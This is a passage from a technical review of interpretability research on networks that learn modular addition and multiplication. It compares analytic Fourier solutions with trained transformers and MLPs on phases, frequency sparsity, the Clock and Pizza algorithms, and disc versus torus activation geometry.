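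The evidence on phases is less direct. At each key frequency w, the columns of the map define two weighted sums of the neurons, one that multiplies cos(wc) in the logits and one that multiplies sin(wc). If the phase constraint holds and the neurons are diverse, the first sum should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) and the second should be the same multiple of sin(w(a + b)). If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, the terms in each sum would largely cancel.

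Nanda and colleagues computed the sums from the actual activations. The predicted wave explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance across the ten sums. The two multiples are also close, both 44.1 for frequency 14, and 66.6 and 67.8 for frequency 42. Four more training runs, each with three or four key frequencies, gave similar results, although the multiples for frequency 40 in one run were 98.2 and 81.3. One would expect such a mismatch if the neurons did not fully cancel an unwanted wave.

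These sums pool all the neurons of a frequency, so they test the phase constraint only on average. Phase errors of +40° in half the neurons and −40° in the other half would shrink both sums by the same factor and leave their form unchanged. A histogram of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ over individual neurons, as in the two-layer case, would show whether each neuron satisfies the constraint.

### Neurons that do not fit

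Some trained neurons differ from the formula in their frequencies as well as their phases. McCracken and colleagues report neurons with secondary frequencies, which appear as smaller peaks beside the main one in the Fourier transform. They attribute this partly to the shared embedding, since a cluster of neurons at one frequency can slightly alter the vectors that all the others use. In networks for p = 91, a secondary peak usually has a magnitude below 7.5, compared with more than 60 for the main peak. A secondary peak of that size has less than an eighth of the main peak's amplitude and less than 2% of its energy.

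These peaks fade as networks get wider. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 models of each architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons, and found that a single frequency fitted the preactivations better as width increased. Secondary frequencies therefore look like a side effect of limited width.

A few neurons are harder to reconcile with the formula because they learn waves at half-integer frequencies. The formula can treat a + b and its remainder mod p as the same angle because a wave with a whole-number frequency returns to its starting value after p steps. At a half-integer frequency, the wave's sign is reversed after p steps, so this fails whenever a + b is at least p. McCracken and colleagues call these fine-tuning neurons, and their Fourier transforms have peaks at several multiples of a base frequency. About 25% of the training runs in their study of p =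 91 contained some. Gromov's theory doesn't cover these neurons because it assumes whole-number frequencies. Even the standard of shared relations therefore describes most, but not necessarily all, of the neurons in a trained network.

### What symmetries do to activations

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that comparing activations instead of weights doesn't remove the problem of arbitrariness. Their results concern networks with one hidden layer, so they apply directly to the two-layer networks here but not to the transformer.

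Theiss and colleagues consider a wide range of weight symmetries, including some that exist only when a network has more neurons than it needs. For example, one can add two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so that their contributions cancel, or split a neuron into two copies whose output weights add up to the original's. They show that all the symmetries on their list affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling a feature, or by reversing one of these changes. Here, a feature is the activity of one neuron across all inputs.

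These three operations are enough to change the geometry of the activations a great deal. A standard way to describe that geometry is a table giving, for every pair of inputs, the inner product of their activation vectors. One then correlates the tables of two networks. For ReLU and similar functions, Theiss and colleagues prove the following about networks that symmetries connect, all of which compute the same function:

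- The range of correlations with a fixed reference table grows with width until it reaches a limit, and this limit doesn't depend on the function.
- If the reference table comes from another network with the same activation function and the same inputs, the upper limit is 1, even if that network computes something else entirely.
- If the input vectors, each with a constant 1 appended, are linearly independent, correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1 are possible with any reference.

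The last result doesn't apply to the full table of modular addition, because the 12,769 input pairs for p = 113 span only 225 dimensions when written as stacked one-hot vectors. The other two results do apply to a ReLU network with one-hot inputs. A high or low similarity score between two wide networks is therefore weak evidence of whether they share a computation.

Theiss and colleagues also give conditions that remove the ambiguity. Among all the networks connected by symmetries, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have no superfluous features if a feasibility condition holds. Each feature's contribution to the function then determines its weight in the geometry. If an independence condition also holds, the geometry is unique. Weight decay penalizes the same sum of squares, so it should push training towards these networks, although it may not reach the minimum.

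A similar calculation for a quadratic neuron in the analytic solution shows that minimizing the sum of squared weights can fix the neuron's scale but gives no reason to prefer one set of phases. In the formula, the squares of a neuron's input weights add up to p, and those of its output weights add up to p/2. Multiplying the input weights by c and dividing the output weights by c² leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged and makes the total c²p + p/(2c⁴), which is smallest at c = 1. The formula's equal amplitudes therefore minimize the sum of squares. The phases don't affect this sum, because shifting a cosine doesn't change the sum of its squares.

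The symmetries on the list also do not connect every pair of networks with equal outputs, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that they do. For example, the two 24-neuron networks for p = 7 have equal outputs, but the listed symmetries do not connect them.

The strictest standard that the published weights support is therefore shared relations. Trained two-layer networks meet it closely, with some spread in the phases and noise in the cosines. The transformer's output weights meet it very closely in frequency, but the evidence for the phase constraint holds only for averages over many neurons. The transformer's input weights have an exact counterpart in the formula only when attention is constant.

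## Comparing the frequencies used

For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies. Gromov's formula uses all of them, and so do two-layer networks trained on one-hot inputs. Nanda and colleagues' main transformer uses five, and their four other runs use three or four. The number of frequencies is the most visible difference between the formula and the transformer, and researchers disagree about how much it matters.

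### How to measure sparsity

All the usual measures start from the energy at each frequency. For an embedding matrix, one takes the Fourier transform of each column as a function of a, then sums the squared amplitudes at frequency k over all columns. The square root of this energy is the norm at that frequency. A spectrum is sparse if a few frequencies hold most of the energy, and dense if the energy is spread out.

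The simplest summary is the share of energy in the top few frequencies. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, summarizes the whole spectrum. With the n norms sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ).

It is 0 if all the norms are equal and close to 1 if only one frequency has a nonzero norm. The inverse participation ratio, which the previous section applied to single neurons, also works for a whole embedding and is again higher for a sparser spectrum. However, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of modular multiplication, uses the same name for a quantity that is lower for a sparser spectrum and roughly counts the frequencies.

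One can also count key frequencies with a threshold (Nguyen's is five times the median norm), or count the neurons that have nearly all their energy at one frequency. Here is what each measure gives for two idealized networks with p = 113, in which every neuron has a single frequency:

| Measure | Five equal frequencies | All 56 equal |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the top five | 100% | 9% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.91 | 0 |
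| Inverse participation ratio of the embedding | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Reciprocal of that ratio | 5 | 56 |
| Frequencies above five times the median norm | 5 | 0 |
| Single-frequency neurons | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows need some care. No frequency passes the threshold in a network that uses all of them equally, so a count of zero key frequencies can mean that the network uses every frequency or that it uses none. The share of single-frequency neurons is the same for the formula and the transformer because it describes each neuron separately. The two networks differ in how many different frequencies their neurons use in total.

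### Two readings of the mismatch

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) compared both kinds of network for p = 29, where there are 14 frequencies. The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, measures how strongly two inputs are linked through the weights. It is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at those two inputs. Computing it for every two of the 841 inputs, each a pair of numbers, gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are patterns over the inputs. Lin tested whether these patterns are Fourier waves.

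In a two-layer network of Gromov's type, the first 56 eigenvectors cover the waves in a and in b at all 14 frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each input at each frequency). Their overlap with the 28 waves in a is 27.54 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random directions. The next 56 eigenvectors cover the waves in a + b and a − b, and their overlap with the 28 waves in a + b is 26.53 out of 28. The transformer in the reported run has only two key frequencies, 1 and 12. The first five eigenvectors for its unembedding matrix have an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with the four waves in a + b at those frequencies.

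Lin concludes that the transformer learns a different algorithm from the MLP, and gives the sparse set of frequencies as a major difference. In the paper's introduction, however, Lin calls the two algorithms similar. McCracken and colleagues treat them as one algorithm that can run on more or fewer frequencies.

Lin's two networks differ in much more than attention. The MLP has one-hot inputs, 512 squaring neurons and a squared-error loss, and trained on 70% of the pairs. The transformer has a learned embedding, 256 ReLU neurons and a cross-entropy loss, and trained on 50%. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences makes the transformer sparse.

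### Sparsity without attention

McCracken and colleagues changed fewer things at once. They trained MLPs with 1,024 neurons per layer on moduli n from 59 to 66, using the same learning rate and weight decay throughout. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned about n/2 frequencies, or roughly 30. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer cut this to a few. None of these networks has attention, so a network doesn't need attention to learn only a few frequencies.

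The result for the embedding is surprising because a learned embedding does not let the network compute anything new. It only replaces one matrix of input weights with a product of two matrices. With 128 embedding dimensions and at most 66 numbers, this product can equal any matrix that the one-hot network could have, so the cause must lie in training.

McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why trained networks use so few frequencies. Weight decay is one possible cause. For a single matrix, it penalizes the sum of the squared singular values (the energy), which doesn't depend on how many directions share it. For a product of two matrices, the smallest possible penalty is twice the sum of the singular values, which is lower when fewer directions hold the same energy. Each frequency takes up two directions, a cosine and a sine, so for p = 113, spreading the same energy evenly over 56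 frequencies instead of five would multiply this penalty by √(112/10), or about 3.3. This explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't directly account for the effect of a second hidden layer, where a nonlinearity separates the two matrices.

The number of frequencies also grows very slowly with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with a learned embedding on moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013. A logarithmic curve closely fits the counts for MLPs and for transformers with constant or learned attention. Changing the width from 128 to about 8,200 neurons shifted the counts, but they still grew logarithmically. Extra layers reduced the counts slightly.

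Attention could still make a network sparser than it would otherwise be. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, measured the energy in the learned embeddings of three networks for p = 97:

| Network | Top five frequencies | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with GELU | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 74.7% |
| MLP with ReLU | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 | 75.6% |
| Transformer | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 98.5% |

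If energy were spread equally across all frequencies, any five would hold about 10% of it, so all three embeddings are fairly sparse. This fits McCracken and colleagues' finding, since the MLPs here have learned embeddings. Manir and Rupa suggest that self-attention promotes sparsity and accounts for the transformer's higher figure.

The evidence for that is weak. The table uses one seed per network. The MLPs were also trained using gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 0.001, while the transformer was trained using AdamW and a weight decay of 5. Manir and Rupa found that such differences can mislead. In their experiments on training time, an apparent 2.18-fold gap between the two architectures shrank to 1.11-fold after they corrected the training settings, though it was 1.90-fold with the best weight decay for each. An MLP trained with AdamW across a range of weight decays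 would be a better control.

One of the transformer's five frequencies is 0, which is the average of the embedding and carries no information about *a*. The two MLPs share frequencies 6 and 21, which the paper presents as a sign of a common solution. Two random sets of five frequencies out of 48 would share at least two about 8% of the time. The MLPs also used the same seed, so similar starting weights may have favoured the same frequencies.

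### Why five frequencies are enough

Suppose that each frequency adds its wave in a + b − c to the logits with amplitude 1. For p = 113, the margins are:

| Frequencies | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Margin | Margin per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.48 |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 56.5 | 1.01 |

The second row uses the key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues. The strongest competing candidate is off by 16. It scores 0.99, 0.96 and 0.94 at frequencies 14, 35 and 42, but only 0.34 at frequency 41 and −0.65 at frequency 52. The trained network's amplitudes aren't equal, so its actual margin will differ.

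All three rows have the same average gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones. A cosine of any frequency sums to zero over the 113 candidates and equals 1 at the correct one, so it averages −1/112 over the other 112. The average gap is 1 + 1/112, or about 1.009, per frequency. With one frequency, the gaps are very uneven and the smallest is tiny. More frequencies even them out, and with all 56, every gap equals the average.

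Gromov's formula also works with only five frequencies. The eight-neuron groups from the earlier p = 7 example work for any modulus, because whether their unwanted waves cancel depends only on the phases. For p = 113, a network with one such group at each of the five key frequencies has 40 neurons. It answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, since the best wrong answer in the table scores well below 5. Gromov therefore chose to write the solution with every frequency, but the method doesn't require it. This supports McCracken and colleagues' view that the number of frequencies alone doesn't distinguish two algorithms. It doesn't settle whether the transformer processes each frequency the way the formula does.

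### How many random frequencies suffice

Nanda's five frequencies might be an unusually good choice. McCracken and colleagues address this with a theorem about frequencies drawn at random. Let m be the number of frequencies, and assume that each adds a cosine of amplitude 1 to the logits. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 and the denominator is 2.45, so m must exceed 3.86. Four random frequencies therefore have at least an even chance of a margin above 0.4. Raising the probability to 90% takes six frequencies. Doubling the modulus adds only 0.57 to the bound, which explains how a few frequencies can still be enough for a modulus in the thousands.

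The proof involves approximations, and McCracken and colleagues call the result a heuristic in places. They replace 1 − cos x with x²/2, which overstates the margin because x²/2 is always at least as large, but the error is small for the near misses that matter most. Other steps make the bound too cautious. Setting m = 4 in the expression just before the last approximation gives a probability of about 89%, and m = 3 gives 56%.

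The theorem also doesn't predict how many frequencies a trained network will learn. It shows that a logarithmic number is enough, and the measured counts grow at the same rate, but one-hot networks with a single hidden layer learn about n/2 frequencies, though far fewer would be enough. Some networks learn only one frequency, but they have small margins and appear only at the extremes of the training settings that McCracken and colleagues tried.

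### The maximum-margin argument for all frequencies

Morwani and colleagues proved that maximum-margin networks use every frequency. The maximum is taken over networks whose weights have the same norm, because scaling up the weights would increase any margin. For two inputs, this is the L₂,₃ norm, which is calculated by cubing the Euclidean length of each neuron's full weight vector, adding the cubes over all neurons, and taking the cube root.

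Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k inputs, for networks that raise each preactivation to the power k. With at least 2^(2k−2)·(p − 1) neurons, the largest possible margin at norm 1 is

2·k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2)).

For two inputs and p = 113, the theorem requires 448 neurons and the largest margin is 0.00023. A network built from the formula with all 56 frequencies reaches this margin exactly if its unwanted waves cancel. The 40-neuron network with five frequencies reaches 48% of that margin at the same norm.

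The choice of norm determines whether using more frequencies gives a larger margin. In a squaring network, a neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights. The L₂,₃ norm is also based on cubes, so spreading the weights over more neurons at a fixed norm doesn't reduce the total amplitude. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squares, and spreading the weights at a fixed sum of squares does reduce it. If two formula networks have the same sum of squares and eight neurons per frequency, the one with all 56 frequencies has a total amplitude about 3.3 times smaller than the one with five. Its margin per unit of amplitude is only 2.1 times larger, so the network with five frequencies has the larger margin, by a factor of 1.6.

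The maximum-margin theorem therefore gives good reason to expect a network to learn all frequencies under the theorem's own norm, but not under weight decay in general. The one-hot MLPs of McCracken and colleagues had weak weight decay and still learned roughly n/2 frequencies, so the path of training must matter too. Width doesn't explain why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses so few frequencies, because it has 512 neurons and the theorem requires only 448. But the theorem doesn't cover that transformer's learned embedding, attention or ReLU.

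Li and colleagues checked their result on sums of four inputs with p = 47, using a network with 2,944 neurons. After training, almost every neuron had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. They also trained a one-layer transformer with 160 attention heads on sums of four inputs with p = 31, and concluded that attention learns similarly to the MLP.

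Their evidence for the transformer is the product of the key and query matrices, which determines how much attention one number gives to another. In the heads they plotted, this product is a wave in both numbers, with energy at a few frequencies. This is a similarity because it shows that the attention weights are built from cosines. They did not count the frequencies across the whole transformer, so we can't tell whether it uses many or few.

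### Whether the frequencies must be the same

A stricter comparison would require two networks to use the same frequencies, but the transformer would fail it against a copy trained from a different seed. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs from 100,000 seeds for each of the moduli 89 and 91, and every frequency appeared about equally often. If two runs for p = 113 each picked five of the 56 frequencies independently at random, they would share none 61% of the time.

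The frequencies in a run depend slightly on each other, so the choice isn't completely random. For modulus 91, a run that has frequency 2 is less likely to also have 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues suggest that closely related frequencies would raise the scores of the same wrong answers.

For a prime modulus, the task gives no reason to prefer one frequency over another. Relabelling the numbers by multiplying them all by the same u (mod p) preserves addition but changes the frequency of a wave. For p = 113, a wave of frequency 14 looks irregular when plotted over 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the order 0, 8, 16, 24 and so on, it makes one smooth cycle, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than the modulus. McCracken and colleagues use this reordering to compare neurons of different frequencies, and find that reordered neurons from an MLP and from transformers with constant and learned attention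 look alike.

Relabelling can turn any single frequency into any other, but it can't turn every set of frequencies into every other set of the same size. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of 56 frequencies, and relabelling by multiplication can produce at most 56 sets from any one of them. Two networks with five frequencies each can therefore differ slightly in their margins and in which wrong answers have logits closest to the correct one's. These differences are real, but they matter little to whether the networks use the same mechanism.

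### Sparsity depends on the basis

Reordering the numbers in equal steps moves the peaks of a spectrum but doesn't change how many there are. Other reorderings can make a dense spectrum sparse, as with modular multiplication.

Multiplication becomes addition if one replaces each number by its discrete logarithm. For p = 7, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
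|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The discrete logarithm of a number mod 7, in base 3, is the power to which 3 must be raised to give that number. Multiplying 4 by 5 means adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which is 3 (mod 6), and 3 is the logarithm of 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. A network that can add on a circle of p − 1 positions can therefore multiply mod p, if its embedding stores waves in the logarithm. Zero has no logarithm, so it needs separate treatment.

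Nguyen trained the same transformer as Nanda and colleagues, with the same training settings, to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 mod 113. The network grokked between about 9,000 and 14,000 passes through the data. Nguyen then analyzed it twice, with the numbers in their usual order and in the order of their logarithms to base 3:

| Measure | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
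| Approximate number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its top frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The weights are the same in both columns. A count of frequencies therefore has no meaning until one says how the numbers are ordered.

Number theory predicts the flat spectrum in the usual order. A classical result about Gauss sums implies that a cosine and sine pair in the logarithm has equal energy at every nonzero frequency of the ordinary Fourier transform over p numbers. Nguyen's transform is over 112 numbers instead of 113, so its spectrum is only nearly flat. By the same result, the embedding of a transformer trained on addition would look dense in logarithm order.

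A Gini coefficient of 0.58 is consistent with four key frequencies. Four equal peaks with nothing else would give 0.93, but the coefficient is sensitive to a faint background because it uses norms rather than energies. If the four peaks were 24 times as high as an even background, the spectrum would have a Gini coefficient of 0.58 and count as 4.2 frequencies, and the peaks would still hold about 98% of the energy.

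The four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 alternates between +1 and −1, so it only separates squares mod 113, which have even logarithms, from non-squares, which have odd ones. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 can't distinguish a number from its negative, because the logarithms of the two differ by 56 and all three waves repeat after 56 steps. Only frequency 47 distinguishes them. With equal amplitudes, the four frequencies would give a margin of 0.87, so they are enough to solve the task.

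Someone who chooses an order after looking at the weights can make almost any single list look regular. The logarithm avoids this problem because the task determines it. There are 48 possible bases for the logarithm mod 113, but changing the base only renames the frequencies and doesn't change the Gini coefficient.

Doshi and colleagues had also predicted the logarithm two years earlier, from an analytic solution in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024). They took Gromov's formula for addition, replaced p with p − 1 and a, b and c with log a, log b and log c, and added one neuron to handle zero. They then trained a two-layer network with 500 neurons on multiplication for p = 97. After reordering its weights by logarithm, they found that the inverse participation ratio of its neurons rose during training towards the formula's value of 1.

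Nguyen says that earlier work missed the structure by using the ordinary Fourier transform, and gives two examples. The first is a 2024 study of modular polynomials by Furuta and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on multiplication used all frequencies without a clear sparse structure. Nguyen attributes this result to the order of the numbers. The second is *Grokking Modular Polynomials* by Doshi and colleagues, but here the criticism seems mistaken, since they reorder the weights before measuring them.

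Their formula is dense for a different reason. It uses every frequency even in logarithm order, just as Gromov's does for addition. For multiplication too, then, the analytic solution uses all frequencies while the transformer uses only a few.

Follow-up runs by Nguyen on ten primes from 59 to 113 gave four to seven key frequencies each. With different seeds for p = 113, about 80% of the runs showed the same mechanism, with Gini coefficients from 0.45 to 0.61. The paper calls the mechanism universal, although it leaves about one run in five unexplained. It reports only spectra and a related decomposition of the embedding, and no ablations. The waves in the logarithm are clearly present in the weights and activations, but showing that the network depends on them would require removing them and measuring how much performance drops.

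## Comparing the shape of activations

Two networks can use the same frequency but arrange their inputs differently. We can compare the arrangements by recording the m preactivations of a frequency cluster of m neurons for every input pair. Each of the p² pairs gives a point with m coordinates, and together these points form a cloud. Two clusters can produce clouds of the same shape even if their neurons have no phase in common, so this comparison avoids one of the problems with comparing weights.

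Two clusters agree geometrically if some map from an allowed class carries one cloud onto the other, taking the point for each pair (a, b) to the point for the same pair. The verdict depends on the class:

- Rotations, together with a change of overall scale, keep all angles and relative distances.
- Invertible linear maps may stretch or shear the cloud, but they keep its rank, which is the number of dimensions it spans.
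- Linear projections may also flatten the cloud, so they can lower its rank and merge points.
- Continuous deformations may bend the cloud in any way that a continuous map can undo, and they keep its holes.

*Persistent topology for natural data analysis* (2017), a survey of topological methods, sums up the difficulty of choosing between geometry and topology: "geometry is too rigid, but topology is too free".

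### The Clock and the Pizza

The dispute about modular addition began when Zhong and colleagues described two ways to use a circular embedding. Both start from the points v(a) = (cos wa, sin wa) and v(b) = (cos wb, sin wb). In the Clock, which is the rotation account of Nanda and colleagues, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. The result is the point (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) on the circle. In the Pizza, the network only averages the two points:

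½(v(a) + v(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This midpoint lies inside the circle. Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, up to a half turn, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, 0.26 from the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195°, 0.97 from the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the correct sum for both pairs. A network can double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

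The two algorithms give different logits for a candidate c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza therefore works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. Using several frequencies helps, because a pair nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another.

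Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers for p = 59, Model A with constant attention and Model B with standard, learned attention. They reduced Model A's embedding to a single circle at a time and checked how well the Pizza and Clock formulas predicted all 59³ logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance for each of three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas are similar enough that logits following the Pizza formula exactly would still score about 80% on the Clock formula, so the 75% is not partial support for the Clock. In Model B, by contrast, the correct logits of an isolated circle varied with a + b but not with a − b.

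### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

To sort many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Let Q(a, b, c) be the logit of candidate c, E(a) the embedding of a, and L(a, b) the logit of the correct answer. Gradient symmetricity is the average, over a set of triples (a, b, c), of the cosine similarity between

∂Q(a, b, c)/∂E(a) and ∂Q(a, b, c)/∂E(b).

It is 1 if a small change in either embedding always has the same effect on the logits. Distance irrelevance is the ratio

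(average over d of the standard deviation of L(i, i + d) across i) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs).

It is 0 if the correct logit depends only on the difference between the inputs, and close to 1 if the difference is irrelevant. Both measures have simple values for the exact formulas:

| | Exact Pizza | Model A | Model B | Exact Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.994 | 0.334 | 0 |
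| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | undefined |

The Pizza's gradients with respect to the two embeddings are equal because its logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings. For the Clock at one frequency, the cosine similarity of the two gradients is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B is about a third of the way from the Clock to the Pizza on this measure.

Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact Clock, because every pair has the same correct logit and the ratio is 0/0. A high score for a real network therefore reflects variation that the Clock formula doesn't predict. If this variation is equally large at every distance, distance accounts for 97% of the variance in the correct logits at a score of 0.17, and 28% at a score of 0.85.

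Both measures use only the logits and their gradients, not the shape of the hidden activations. Zhong and colleagues explicitly define the Pizza by the factor in a − b rather than by the circuit that produces it, so their distinction is closer to a comparison of outputs than of geometry.

They then trained transformers with mixtures ranging from fully constant to fully learned attention. Networks with little learned attention scored as Pizzas and those with a lot scored as Clocks. The transition was fairly sharp, and in wider networks it came at a higher share of learned attention. Learned attention makes a Clock possible but doesn't guarantee one. After several tries, they found a transformer of width 1,024 with fully learned attention that scored 0.995 and 0.156, which makes it a Pizza.

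These results leave out many networks because Zhong and colleagues kept only runs whose embeddings formed clean circles. Of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy, 34% passed that test, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

### Equal phases produce the Pizza pattern

The analytic solution shows where the dependence on a − b comes from. Multiplying a squared preactivation by its output weight gives nine waves, and all but the useful one have a leftover phase if φ₁ and φ₂ are independent. Averaged over independent phases, a group of quadratic neurons with the phase constraint φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ therefore contributes

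½ cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's logit, apart from the scale.

Now suppose that φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron. As in the network of He and colleagues, which shares its input weights, the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c then survive the averaging, each with size ¼. Since

cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c)) = 2 cos(w(a + b − c)) cos(w(a − b)),

the average becomes

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) · [1 + cos(w(a − b))].

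The bracket equals 2cos²(w(a − b)/2), so this is the Pizza's logit with a squared cosine in place of the absolute value.

With ReLU, the pattern is the same but the formula isn't. The preactivation of an equal-phase neuron is

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

and ReLU passes a change of scale straight through. Averaging over all phases φ gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)) times a constant, which is exactly the Pizza formula. (A finite group of neurons approximates this average in the way that a sum approximates an integral.) Here are the factors for p = 59 and frequency 1:

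| Distance between a and b | Bracket, squaring neurons | Share of its maximum | Share of the maximum with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 29 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.027 |

The result for independent phases holds for any activation function. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and spread evenly around the circle, then so are the angles wa + φ₁ and wb + φ₂, whatever a and b are. The inputs can then affect the average only through the output weight, where they appear only as a + b − c. With equal phases, the two angles always differ by w(a − b), and averaging over φ cannot remove this difference.

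A network can therefore score as a Clock on both measures without containing the Clock's point on the circle at any stage before its nonlinearity. For example, a wide quadratic cluster with independent phases computes exactly the same function of the two embedding vectors as the Clock, so it has the same gradients and logits. But it doesn't need attention, and its preactivations contain no products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*.

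Zhong and colleagues' experiments on networks without attention fit this. One network concatenated the two embeddings, so it could give each neuron two separate phases, and it had very high distance irrelevance. They described this network as radically different from the one that adds the embeddings, and left it for future work.

### Disc and torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worked out the shape of the preactivation cloud directly from the phases. They assume simple neurons. Expanding the two cosines of a simple neuron gives

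cos φ₁ cos wa − sin φ₁ sin wa + cos φ₂ cos wb − sin φ₂ sin wb.

Every neuron in the cluster is therefore a fixed combination of the same four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. If φ₁ = φ₂ = φ, the four terms collapse into two:

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Their theorem covers phases that vary randomly from neuron to neuron and have the same distribution for both inputs. If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, the table of preactivations (p² rows and one column per neuron) almost surely has rank 2, and the cloud is the set of all sums v(a) + v(b), which fills a disc. Otherwise the rank is 4, and the cloud is the set of all pairs (v(a), v(b)). This set is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because it has one circle for a and another for b.

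The Clock's point on the circle can't arise from simple neurons at all, since no combination of the four numbers equals cos(w(a + b)) for all inputs. That makes three candidate shapes:

| | Circle (Clock) | Disc (Pizza) | Torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | v(a + b) | v(a) + v(b) | v(a) and v(b) side by side |
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distinct points, p = 59 | 59 | 1,770 | 3,481 |
| Distance from centre | constant | 0.05 to 2 | constant |
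| Betti numbers | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |

Betti numbers count the holes in a shape. As *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) explains, the first counts connected pieces, the second loops and the third enclosed hollows, and none changes under continuous deformation.

The number of distinct points in each shape depends on which input pairs share a point. The torus has a separate point for every pair. The disc merges only (a, b) with (b, a), which loses no information the task needs. The circle merges all pairs with the same sum, so a network that had reached the circle would have finished the addition.

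The cloud is also a disc if the phases differ by the same amount, φ₂ − φ₁, in every neuron. One circle is then rotated relative to the other, and the rank is still 2. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and in one of them the two circles didn't quite line up. That model still behaved as a Pizza, but its logits were strongest for pairs at a fixed offset instead of pairs with a = b.

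Separate embeddings could also have placed the two circles in different planes, and adding them would then have produced a torus. This doesn't seem to have usually happened, since results with separate embeddings were very similar to those with a shared one. Training therefore seems to favour the disc when the network adds the two vectors, even without a shared embedding. This is possibly because the disc takes up two directions per frequency and the torus four, and weight decay on a product of matrices penalizes extra directions.

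Training produces a different shape when the inputs are one-hot and a and b have separate weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports independent input phases for such networks, so by the theorem their clusters are tori.

### What trained networks show

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled Pizza and the other Clock. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to one frequency cluster in each model. If the phases are evenly spread, the four directions of a torus should each account for 25% of the variance, and the two directions of a disc for 50% each.

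Both released models gave discs, with more than 99% of the variance in the first two components. A network that adds the embeddings and passes them straight to an MLP (MLP-Add) also gave a disc. MLP-Concat gave a torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four components.

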